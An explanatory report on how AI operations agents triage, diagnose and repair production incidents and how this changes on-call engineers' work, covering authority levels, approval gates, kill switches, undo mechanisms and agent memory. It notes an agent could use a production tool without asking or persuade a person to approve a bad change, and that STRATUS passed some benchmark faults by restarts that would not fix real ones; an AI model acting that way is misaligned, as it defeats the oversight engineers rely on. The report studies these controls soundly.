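# How AI systems that run production operations change the work and situational awareness of on-call engineers

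## What do on-call engineers do, and what can AI now do in their place?

An on-call engineer has to answer alerts about a company's online services, and get those services working again, during an assigned period. The services run in production, meaning on the live systems that users depend on, as opposed to test systems. O'Reilly's *On-Call*, a chapter by engineers at Google, describes the work as diagnosing, mitigating, fixing or escalating incidents. An incident is a period in which a service fails its users or is about to. Companies have begun to give parts of this work to operations agents, which are AI systems that gather evidence and use tools in a loop to deploy, monitor or repair a production service. Following one ordinary incident from start to finish makes it easier to see which parts an agent could take over and how that would affect the engineer.

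### A slow checkout

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that releases a new version of its payment service. The new version keeps data it may need again in a cache with no size limit, and memory fills up. The program repeatedly stalls while it tries to free memory, so payments slow down. The checkout service stops waiting and resends its payment requests. This puts more load on the already slow payment service, and customers abandon their orders.

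A careful company would have tried the release on a few customers first. In a canary release, engineers send a change to a small share of traffic and compare the results with the rest. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. If the canary does much worse than the rest, the deployment software can stop and perform a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. According to the same chapter, however, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. If the shop ran its canary for an hour on a quiet morning, and the cache takes most of a day to fill, the canary would look healthy and the release would go out to everyone.

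That evening the alert goes off. Monitoring software checks the telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces a running system emits). When checkout times cross a threshold, it sends a page to the engineer's phone. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, engineers there typically have 5 minutes to respond for a user-facing service and 30 for a less urgent one. The limits are short because a service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter.

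The engineer starts with triage, which means working out which alerts belong together, how bad the problem is and who should deal with it. Here the checkout, the payment service and the queue of orders behind them may all be setting off alarms about one fault. Mitigation often has to come before diagnosis. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the root cause, for example by diverting traffic or switching off some subsystems, and to save the logs for later.

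Diagnosis is difficult here because the alert points to the wrong service. Checkout is slow, and its retries can make it look worse than the payment service that caused the problem. A request trace, which records one request's path through the system, would show the time being spent on payment calls. A memory graph would show the payment service's usage climbing since the release. An experienced engineer would probably check recent releases early anyway, since Google reports that new program versions and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents.

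An engineer following the team's runbook, its written instructions for known types of failure, might restart a slow service. The restart would empty the cache, and checkout would speed up until the cache filled again. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the service meets its target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state. Time to recovery, a common measure of success, is how long a service takes to work again after an incident begins. A team could easily understate it by treating the incident as over when the restart speeds up checkout.

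After the incident, the team holds a review, or postmortem. They write a timeline, work out what allowed the failure and agree on repairs, which under Google's *Incident Management Guide* go into the team's ordinary backlog. For the shop, these might be a limit on the cache and a longer canary that tracks memory. Google found that one incident takes about 6 hours of work on average, counting analysis, repair, the postmortem and bug fixes, so it limits engineers to two incidents per 12-hour shift. If the outage lasts minutes, most of that work must happen after the service is back, and an agent that only shortens the outage will not save those hours.

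Engineers call some of this work toil: manual, repetitive operational work that leaves no lasting improvement. Google's *Eliminating Toil* adds that a machine could do it just as well, and that it grows in proportion to the service. Restarting the payment service every night would be toil, but limiting the cache would not, because that improvement lasts. Answering pages also counts as toil. In Google's surveys, its reliability engineers spent an average of about 33% of their time on toil, though some reported 80%. Those figures are from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which is about a decade old; a completely rewritten second edition now covers AI. Toil is the obvious work to automate, but doing it also keeps engineers in regular contact with the running system, and automation reduces that contact.

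### Four levels of authority

Operations software has long scored telemetry for anomalies and ranked suspect services, following the same steps for every incident. An AI operations agent instead chooses each step based on what it has just found. For example, if it finds that checkout is slow, it can pull the request traces. If it then traces the delay to payments, it can pull the record of recent releases. If the evidence is inconclusive, it can stop and call a person.

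Zhao and colleagues classify these systems by authority, meaning the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. Their scale starts at zero, for programs that only score or rank the data someone gives them, and has four levels above that.

| Authority level | What the agent may do | In the checkout incident | What the engineer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Reads the alert and the release notes, and suggests a rollback | Chooses the evidence, decides, and carries out every step |
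| Read-only investigation | Choose and run its own queries | Finds that payment memory began to climb after the release | Judges the conclusion and makes every change |
| Changes with approval | Prepare or carry out a specific action that a person has accepted | Prepares the rollback, shows what it would change, and waits | Accepts or rejects the action at an approval gate |
| Changes alone within fixed limits | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions from a list agreed beforehand | Rolls back the release, then checks checkout times and queues | Sets the limits, reviews exceptions, and takes over if the agent fails |

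An AI system's level of authority depends on what it is allowed to do, not on how capable it is. A crude script that may restart servers without approval is at the highest level, while even a very capable model with read-only access is only an investigator. A company can also set different levels for different tasks. The shop could let its agent restart a payment server without approval, require approval for a rollback, and give it no write access to the customer database. Zhao and colleagues expect AI systems to gain wider authority through many narrow permissions like these rather than through one universal operator. They also call for more safeguards at each higher level. Approved changes would need a preview and a way to undo them, and an agent acting alone would need trials on a small share of traffic, checks that the service has recovered, and a kill switch.

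Only two of the 22 audited systems made changes themselves. But Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents the company is building, called AI Operator, that mitigate incidents autonomously within execution guardrails called Actus. One reason it gives is that human code review cannot keep up with the volume of machine-generated code.

At the two lower levels, the engineer still repairs the service by hand. Where the agent needs approval, the engineer judges its proposed repair, possibly without having looked for the fault. If the agent acts alone, the engineer may hear nothing until the agent fails. How much this matters depends on what an engineer needs to know to take over.

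### Awareness, mental models and skill

The engineer needs situational awareness. *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, uses a definition from a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the checkout incident, perception is noticing that payment memory is climbing and orders are piling up. Comprehension is realising that the release caused both and that the retries are making things worse. Projection is predicting that a restart will help only until the cache fills again.

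A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a system's parts depend on each other and fail, and it lasts longer than situational awareness. The engineer who wrote the payment service has an excellent mental model of it, but on the first morning back from holiday has almost no situational awareness and may not even know there was a release. Someone with a poor mental model can watch the dashboards all day and perceive a great deal but comprehend little of it, because comprehension draws on the mental model. Skill is the ability to carry out a task, such as writing the query that isolates the slow calls or rolling back without losing orders.

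An agent could affect each of these differently. An engineer can lack awareness within a single incident if the agent did all the investigating, while skill would presumably fade over months. An agent's summary might well improve perception by collecting in seconds what takes a person ten minutes, but leave the engineer with little understanding of why any of it is happening.

### Bainbridge's ironies

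The worry that people may be unable to take over from machines is much older than AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who think human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. People are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be a fairly arbitrary collection. Their work is then mostly to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

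People are bad at the monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, since it is hard to see why human judgment that was too weak to make the decisions should be good enough to approve them.

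Taking over is also hard, because physical skills deteriorate without use, and an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have lost them. Knowledge fades in much the same way, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching alone cannot replace that. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need time to build an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas Google's on-call engineers have 5 minutes to respond.

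Bainbridge also noticed that automation can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to restart the payment service but not roll it back. It restarts the service nine times overnight, checkout recovers each time, and the engineer who is finally paged has to make sense of nine restarts as well as the original fault. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk to software engineers, Reed, an incident manager at the company Chime, says on-call engineers already face this. By the time they arrive, Reed says, automation has often hidden the problem or tried to solve it, and they must untangle both the problem and what the automation did.

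In 1983, the people monitoring automated plants had often once run the process by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on skills later generations would not have. If the same holds for on-call work, the first years with AI agents will look better than the years after them. The most successful automation may also need the greatest investment in training, since the people monitoring it so rarely get to practise doing the work themselves.

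How far any of this applies to on-call engineers is uncertain, because Bainbridge reasoned from scattered studies of plant operators, pilots and laboratory volunteers, none of them about running online services. One hint that it does apply comes from Google, which warned of "operational underload" before operations agents existed. Google said that engineers who spend too long out of touch with production become overconfident or underconfident, and discover the gaps in their knowledge only when an incident occurs. Its remedy was to put every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter.

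But on-call engineers differ from plant operators in several ways. Plant operators used to control the process continuously, whereas on-call engineers have always come to an incident without following what led up to it, sometimes straight from bed. Engineers can often undo a bad release easily by rolling it back, while Bainbridge thought the hard cases were processes that someone has to stabilise because shutting them down is too costly or complex. Google's reliability engineers are also supposed to spend at least half their time on engineering projects, which may keep their understanding of the systems fresh even when they aren't paged. Engineers can also ask an AI agent why it did something, though whether the answer helps needs to be measured.

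Bainbridge's argument is a hypothesis when applied to on-call work. If it holds, engineers who oversee an AI agent will check it poorly, be slow to understand incidents it hands over, and get worse over time at handling incidents alone. Each prediction needs its own evidence because any one could be wrong while the others hold.

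## How do AI agents deploy, monitor and repair a service, and where do people approve?

Engineers who approve an agent's repair, or take over from it, start from what the agent has gathered and written down. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes in detail how one agent at Amazon collects and records this information. Somarouthu's team runs the servers that pass users' requests from Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to AI models. The team also uses Kiro to investigate alarms on those servers, so the figures in this account come from a company describing its own product.

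### From alarm to diagnosis

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because one model's answers were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher, an ordinary program that watches the ticket queues, started an agent session. The agent started with an index of 107 playbooks, each covering one kind of situation, and opened the full text of only the one that matched. According to Somarouthu, putting every runbook into the agent's instructions stops working at about the tenth runbook, because the instructions fill up with advice about alarms that haven't gone off.

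The agent then had to find the cause. A dip in availability on this service might come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different log and often a different account. The agent ran queries with read-only credentials, choosing each one based on the previous result. A lead agent running on the strongest available model can hand routine searches to cheaper models. When a judgment is ambiguous, the system asks models from three providers and collects more evidence if they disagree.

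The agent posted its diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, with each claim linked to the query behind it. It had ruled out everything except a production bug or a capacity scaling problem, and it recommended a next step. The on-call engineer weighed the two possibilities and replied with one sentence, either to file an escalation or to address the bug.

That time covers diagnosis but not recovery, since someone still had to fix the problem. Somarouthu compares it with a human investigation that would not have started at that hour, but whether one would have started depends on the team. An engineer held to Google's 5-minute response limit would already have been investigating for more than 8 minutes.

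Another of Somarouthu's examples is better evidence of the agent's usefulness. A week earlier, an alarm on a different model had looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model. The agent matched every error to the record of where the system had sent that request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers. Investigating further, it found a hidden bug in another system that the service depends on. An engineer could have done the same work, but probably not across dozens of accounts during an incident on a weekend night.

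The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls. The other 3.1% presumably include posting to tickets and correcting documents, since the agent does both. It can also report a problem to the team responsible for another system. If ten agents look at the same incident, a shared tracker ensures that they file only one report.

The team does not give the agent write access to its AWS accounts, so the agent cannot restart or scale anything there with its own credentials. The engineer still decides how to respond. Engineers also control the playbooks. After a new kind of incident, the agent drafts a playbook or a change to an existing one, and a person reviews the draft as they would review code.

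The team has had more trouble with what the agent remembers. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction as a lesson and adds it to every future session. At one point the software that captured these lessons accepted any waiting text, so it stored raw ticket comments as lessons. If an engineer had written "ignore this, it's the load test" on a ticket, that comment could have misled the agent about a real overload months later. The team responded by checking the structure of each lesson and pruning the collection every night. A structure check would catch a stray comment, but not a well-formed lesson that is wrong.

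This failure matters for an agent that cannot change production, because the engineer acts on its diagnosis. Unlike with a bad deployment, nobody sees an error at the time.

### Releases, rollbacks and alert rules

Deployment software was changing production without human approval long before AI agents existed. In automated canary analysis, software compares the canary release with the old version. It often starts new servers on the old version for this comparison, because servers that have been running for weeks behave differently from new ones. It collects the same metrics from both groups, such as errors, response times and memory use, and tests whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. It then follows a rule to continue, pause or roll back the release.

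Chance can often make a good release look bad. Suppose the shop's old payment service fails 1% of requests, and the canary has handled 500. An equally reliable new version would fail about 5 of them on average, but it would fail 10 or more about 3% of the time. If the software checked 30 independent metrics, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm, it would stop about 60% of good releases. The shop could require a bigger difference before stopping a release, or check fewer metrics, but then more bad releases would get through. It could also wait for more traffic, but that would slow every release.

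A rollback trigger is the condition that sets off a rollback, for example a canary error rate more than twice that of the comparison group for ten minutes. Triggers can keep running after the release has reached everyone, which is when they should have caught the shop's slow memory leak. A fixed threshold would catch such a leak late. Anthropic's *Closing the loop on metrics*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes rules from a 1956 quality-control handbook that catch slow drift. One rule raises a flag when four of the last five readings are more than one standard deviation above the mean, and another does so when eight readings in a row are above the mean. If readings are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the mean, any given eight have a 1 in 256 chance of all being above it. If memory use in the payment service climbed all day, it would trigger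 the second rule long before it caused an outage. A healthy cache filling up after a restart would trigger it too, so someone still has to know which metrics have a stable baseline.

In Anthropic's guide, the service owner or a platform engineer picks one metric and writes the detection script, which uses ordinary statistics. The company chooses the agent's tier of authority, and at the highest tier the agent can use the company's existing rollback path.

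An AI agent can add to these older mechanisms by reading the change itself. An agent reviewing the shop's payment release might have noticed the cache with no size limit before the canary began. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a preview feature in its DevOps Agent that reviews code for release readiness and runs tests before deployment.

Agents can also use evidence that threshold rules cannot. Google's Detectr system looks for outages in support tickets, product forums and social media. It discards irrelevant posts, groups reports that seem to describe the same problem, removes noisy groups and writes a structured report for engineers. The volume of complaints gives a rough idea of severity. Detectr can catch failures that no one thought to write an alert for, but only after they affect customers.

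An agent could also write the alert rules. After the checkout incident, it might propose a rule that pages the engineer when payment memory rises for eight readings in a row. It could test the rule on several months of old telemetry and report how many real incidents the rule would have caught and how many useless pages it would have sent. An engineer could then review the rule with those numbers, as Somarouthu's team reviews playbooks. The review matters because people notice within a day when a rule pages too often, but they can easily overlook a rule that never fires, since a healthy service doesn't trigger pages either.

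Finally, an agent can choose a response when rolling back to the last good version isn't safe. If AI tools have helped developers release dozens of changes since that version, a rollback could remove a security patch along with the bug. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it goes in). Google's answer is to switch off only the faulty feature where possible, and otherwise to have AI write and deploy a small fix. The drawback of such a fix is that it puts new code into production during an incident.

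Google also expects the usual waiting periods for canaries to become a bottleneck as AI produces more code, and wants automated checks that evaluate a release at machine speed. Such checks would help with faults that show up quickly, but may not help with the shop's slow leak. To find that leak, the shop would need to read the code or run a test that fills the cache faster.

### Where the approval gate sits

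*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's level of autonomy by the tools it can read with, the tools it can write with, and the gates it cannot bypass. It also separates the ability to propose a change from the ability to carry it out. Microsoft, AWS and Google all let an agent propose repairs, but they involve people at different points in the process.

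Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can act directly on a running system, using any action available through Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. Unlike a script, it might respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. In Review mode, it proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. Agents that only monitor can use a read-only mode.

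Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for incidents in test environments, daily health checks and cost reports. It advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch a trigger to Autonomous mode if they consistently approve its recommendations. That period provides very little evidence about rare types of incident. If a trigger goes off twice a week, the team sees only eight recommendations in four weeks. An agent that is wrong 30% of the time would still get all eight right about 6% of the time.

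Run modes are separate from permissions, which determine what the agent can access. The agent needs both to act on Azure infrastructure. If it lacks a permission, it stops and requests temporary access through Microsoft's identity system, so narrow permissions are not necessarily a fixed limit. The system itself enforces gates on Azure infrastructure operations, which Microsoft distinguishes from the agent's other actions. A company that connects the agent to its own payment tools should therefore check what controls apply before the agent can issue a refund.

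The approval request can be very short. In an example from a demonstration site for the agent, *Run Modes*, the agent reports that checkout is failing because of a setting, proposes changing it back, and offers buttons to approve or deny. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve. The message gives a cause and a repair, but no rival explanations and no estimate of what else the change might affect. That is enough in a demonstration where someone broke the setting on purpose. For the slow checkout, an equally short message proposing to restart the payment service would look just as convincing, whether or not a restart was the right repair.

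In a setup that AWS describes, a person gives approval later, when a code change is ready to merge. AWS's DevOps Agent investigates an incident and recommends a mitigation. The recommendation then goes to Kiro, which runs unattended, edits the application's code or the file that defines its infrastructure, and opens a pull request. The deployment software releases the change only after a developer reviews and merges the pull request.

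The approver here sees the exact lines that will change, in a format developers use every day. The fix also survives the next deployment, which may erase a change made directly on a running server. But the developer can't tell from reading the code change whether the diagnosis was right, and customers wait during review and deployment. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for switching features on and off, uses a similar design for its own alerts. One agent investigates and plans, a second reviews the plan, and a third writes the fix. LaunchDarkly then tags the on-call engineer on the finished pull request, so in a routine case the first human decision may come when the work is nearly done.

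Google uses an agent called AI Operator on its own services. The agent can handle minor incidents alone, but a person has to approve its mitigations for critical operations. After applying a mitigation, it waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the alert remains, the agent investigates again and tries something else. If it cannot find the cause, or the situation is outside its limits, it escalates to an engineer and posts its whole investigation in the incident software.

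AI Operator sends each repair request to a separate control system, Actus, rather than carrying out the repair itself. Actus turns the request into a specific plan, performs a dry run to predict the effect without making the change, and checks that the target has an open incident and that no other action conflicts. The risk assessment takes account of current conditions, because taking a data centre's servers out of service might be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous at peak load. If the risk is too high, Actus withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and requests an engineer's approval. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or remove the agents' independent authority across the company.

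Google's approver sees much more than the person in the Azure example. The interface shows the agent's reasoning step by step, and the engineer can comment on a step or redirect the investigation. Google's command-line tool, a separate assistant, shows a proposed mitigation with the result of its safety check. The extra detail could help an engineer notice a bad assumption, but it takes time to read. The requests that Actus sends back for approval will also tend to be the difficult ones, because an unusual state of production is one of the triggers.

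| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent with Kiro | Google's AI Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a person approves | Before the agent changes Azure infrastructure, in Review mode | Before a code change merges | Before a critical operation, or when Actus finds too much risk |
| What the approver sees | In the demonstration, a cause, a proposed action and two buttons | The lines of code or configuration that will change | The agent's reasoning and its proposed mitigation |
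| What happens without approval | Actions on triggers the customer has switched to Autonomous | Investigation and writing the fix | Mitigation of minor incidents |

Google also has a stricter test than Microsoft for widening an agent's authority. It compares the agent's choices with mitigations that human experts have confirmed were correct for each incident. A choice counts only if the details match, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone is not enough. Google collects these confirmed mitigations through its incident software, which suggests which mitigation an engineer has just used and lets the engineer accept, edit or reject the suggestion. This saves effort, but a tired engineer could accept a wrong suggestion and add an error to the records.

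These gates work only if the agent can't get around them. A model that has a tool for changing production could use it without asking, even if told to ask first. LegalZoom, an online legal services company, removes such tools from the list its model can see. The model has a tool for proposing a change, which sends the proposal to a person in the chat program Slack. If the person approves, separate software makes the change. Even if the model reasons badly, it has no tool for writing to the records, though it could still persuade someone to approve a bad change.

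### Repair without approval

An agent that acts alone needs some protection against making an incident worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that undoes any repair that makes the service worse. It has separate agents for detecting, diagnosing and mitigating failures, and a fourth for undoing changes. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, and ordinary code decides when each agent runs.

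STRATUS needs a number for how bad things are. It counts active alerts (A), broken service commitments (V) and unhealthy machines (L), and gives each a weight:

severity = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L

Before attempting a repair, STRATUS's mitigation agent records the state of the system. It then runs a sequence of commands, called a transaction, and measures severity again. If severity is the same or lower, the change stays. If severity has risen or the system has crashed completely, which counts as infinite severity, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one of the paper's examples, the mitigation agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and severity returns to 15.

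The design guarantees that severity, as the other agents see it between transactions, never rises above its level at the start of the incident. Reading doesn't change the system, a repair that stays in place leaves severity no higher than before, and undoing a repair returns the system to its previous state. Since none of these steps leaves severity higher than it was, severity stays within the limit however many steps the agents take.

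Chen and colleagues assume that only one agent can write at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each transaction has a maximum length, which they set at 20 commands. The proof does not depend on the length limit. The limit is meant to restrict how long an agent has exclusive control and how complicated a single attempt can become, though 20 slow commands could still take a long time.

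STRATUS's one-writer rule applies only to its own agents, but engineers and other software also change production. For example, an on-call engineer might add payment servers while an agent is halfway through a repair. If the repair fails, undoing it might also remove the new servers. Automatic scaling software or another team's deployment could cause the same problem. Google's check for conflicting actions is meant to address this, but it works only if everyone's changes go through the same control system.

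Exactly undoing an agent's changes is harder still. STRATUS blocks actions it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. It records its changes and reverses them starting with the most recent. This suits Kubernetes, widely used software for running services across many machines, because Kubernetes works from a stored description of how the system should look, and an agent can restore the old description. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's data and its interactions with the outside world. If a repair makes the shop charge a customer twice, restoring the old configuration won't refund the extra charge.

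The proof also assumes that the service does not change while the agents read. In the checkout incident, the cache would keep filling and customers would keep retrying, so severity could rise above its starting level without any mistake by an agent. The guarantee therefore covers only harm from the agent's own changes, and it allows such harm during a repair. In another of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. The other agents see only 12 and then 9, but customers are still using the service while severity is 18.

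A repair can also lower severity without fixing anything, as restarting the payment service would. STRATUS treats an incident as over when the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed, and the system's components are healthy. The restarted service would probably pass all three checks. In a similar way, on eight problems from the benchmark ITBench, STRATUS took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected parts. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on real faults that persist.

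Undo seems to help an agent find repairs, as well as limiting the damage from bad ones. Using a model from 2024, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 simulated failures. It repaired three when it could retry without undoing failed attempts, and two when it had only a single attempt. The test was small, but the difference makes sense because an agent that leaves its mistakes in place has to diagnose those as well as the original fault. *STRATUS* is fairly typical in relying on simulations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that the evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

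*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a different safeguard: restricting what an agent can ask for. The agent must build its repair plan from seven permitted types of operation. Before anything runs, a small, separate program checks the plan's scope, its effects and any conflicts. If the plan breaks a rule, the program reports which one, and the agent gets up to three attempts. A second agent then reviews the accepted plan and can still reject it. Because the model cannot express an operation outside the seven types, the design's safety doesn't depend on the model being trustworthy, though the model can still choose the wrong permitted operation.

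## How does the engineer's work change from day to day?

On-call engineers spend only part of a shift repairing the service. They also sort alerts, search logs, answer colleagues' questions and write up what happened. An operations agent can change all of this other work without modifying production systems. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an article by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes one such change in detail. Its figures come from a company promoting its own product, Claude Tag, which lets a team work with Claude in Slack.

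### A shift with Claude as first responder

Malhotra's team runs continuous integration, the system that builds and tests each code change before it merges. A failure there mainly delays Anthropic's own engineers, so a wrong diagnosis probably does less harm than it would in the shop's checkout.

At 10 one evening, a colleague messaged Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Malhotra says this would once have meant an hour at a laptop. Malhotra asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when a feature flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off) was turned on that morning. Claude also found that it was safe to turn the flag back off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

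| Task | Without an agent | With Claude as first responder |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the alert | The engineer checks each alert | Claude checks each alert against written rules, then pages the engineer or leaves it until morning |
| Gathering evidence | The engineer searches logs, metrics and recent changes | Claude runs several searches at once, and engineers add their own theories |
| Deciding | The engineer chooses among explanations and repairs | The engineer still chooses, usually starting from Claude's diagnosis |
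| Acting | The engineer makes the repair | The engineer usually reviews, merges and deploys a fix that Claude wrote |
| Informing others | The engineer answers colleagues' questions | Claude posts a status report that the whole company can read |
| Writing the review | The engineer writes it | Claude drafts it, along with the notes for the next shift |

The first row may affect an engineer's sleep the most. Under Malhotra's example paging rule, Claude pages someone if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment. A rule like this could prevent many useless pages. But if Claude wrongly decides that an alert can wait, the engineer sleeps through the failure and has no reason to check the decision until morning.

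Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, about as long as Amazon's agent took in the Sunday-morning case. An engineer who responds promptly would start sooner, so Claude mainly saves the engineer effort. The median doesn't show how often the first analysis was right.

Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Claude running, gives a more mixed account of the same company in the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* Palcuie describes turning to Claude before checking the monitoring dashboards. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of server errors to about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, most of them dormant, and concluded that this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have filed a bug for another team and would not have called in the people who deal with account abuse.

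Palcuie thinks shift handoffs are probably the simplest gain. The next engineer can read one paragraph with links instead of 200 to 400 messages. This works only if engineers record their work as they go, in a channel Claude can read.

Engineers need to take more care with Claude's drafts of incident reviews. According to Palcuie, the drafts settle too quickly on a single root cause and leave out history that only the team knows, such as why nobody tested the backup database. The team now tells Claude to mark anything it is unsure of, and a review isn't official until people have resolved every mark. Even so, a good draft might save an engineer more time than a faster diagnosis would, since Google's estimate of six hours per incident includes the review.

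### The work that agents add

An engineer has to check the agent's diagnoses and correct them, sometimes repeatedly. When Claude's servers lose a cache of calculations, they have to redo the work, and Palcuie's graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concludes that demand has risen and the company needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected this six or seven times. Palcuie says that a note in Claude's instructions fixes this mistake, but that Claude still confuses correlation with cause in other situations.

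The instructions can become long. Malhotra worked through a real incident with Claude to produce a 617-line file for investigating one class of bug. After each incident, Claude adds a lesson to a shared log, which it reads before the next investigation. If a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the permanent instructions.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) tested their agent with a team of eight on-call engineers at one company, over 17 weeks and 232 tickets. For the first eight weeks, the agent commented on each new ticket, typically within 36 seconds. For the remaining nine, it also compared the runbook with what engineers had done and suggested runbook edits, which people reviewed. One reviewer caught a suggestion to check a log file that didn't exist. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read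 its own feedback directly, because that feedback can lead it to adopt bad solutions.

The suggestions did not lead to more edits. The study's weekly counts add up to 28 runbook changes in the first phase and 21 in the second, although tickets rose from 77 to 155. The first phase may have filled the most obvious gaps. But D'Antonio and Xie noticed that the busiest weeks had few edits per ticket, and they think engineers had less time. Even when an agent drafts an edit in seconds, a reviewer still has to know whether it is right.

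The effect on resolution time is unclear too. D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend, but the average time an alarm ticket stayed open, calculated from their counts, rose from 4.2 days in the first phase to 4.7 in the second. They give no figures from before the agent was deployed, and a ticket can stay open long after the service has recovered.

Setting permissions is also ongoing work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair networks for Microsoft's Azure cloud. An agent gains authority over a category of incident if its results stay above set thresholds for long enough, and loses it automatically if failures rise. People have to choose the categories, the thresholds and the trial period. One measure is how often engineers override the agent, so an engineer who lets doubtful decisions pass also helps it gain authority.

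Malik says the number of incidents needing human attention fell significantly, but gives no figure. If the agent mostly resolves quick incidents, the hours of work could fall by much less than the number of incidents. Suppose a team has 80 routine incidents that take half an hour each and 20 difficult ones that take four hours each, or 120 hours in all. If an agent resolves 90% of the routine ones, the number reaching people falls by 72%, but the hours fall by only 30%. Checking and maintaining the agent would take up some of the hours saved.

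### When the agent fails too

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of September 3, 2026 (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). According to the times in Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026), all three were having problems between 10:43 a.m. and 12:16 p.m. Eastern time. Tauschek found no public evidence of a common cause, but suggests that users and software switching between services may have added to the load. A company with a second AI provider as a backup could have lost both.

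If the company's own services were healthy that morning, losing the agent was mostly an inconvenience. A circular dependency is more serious, because the failure that the agent is supposed to repair also stops the agent from working. Whenever Claude goes down, for example, Palcuie's team has to fix it without using Claude.

Other companies can create the same problem without noticing. An agent needs a model, a way to read telemetry, a login system and often a chat program, and any of these may depend on the same cloud provider as the broken service. In October 2025, a fault in one AWS region disrupted both ChatGPT and Slack. An online shop hosted in that region could have lost its site, its agent and its chat channel together if the agent used an OpenAI model and took instructions in Slack. The problem is older than AI agents. When a maintenance command cut off Meta's network in 2021, the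 company's internal tools failed too, which slowed the recovery.

Failures that affect both the agent and the shop's systems matter far more than the agent's ordinary downtime. Suppose an agent is unavailable 1% of the time. If its failures are unrelated to the shop's, it will be unavailable in about one incident in 100. If 10% of the shop's incidents start with an outage in a cloud region the agent also needs, it will be unavailable in about 11 in 100, and those are likely to include the largest.

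An agent can also fail partway through a repair. Tauschek points out that one failed request may have involved several tool calls and left some changes half-finished, so the engineer has to find out how far the agent got before doing anything else. *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, a webinar by the incident-software company incident.io, lists failures caused by AI providers, such as limiting a customer's requests or changing how a model behaves. An engineer might mistake either for a fault in their own company's system.

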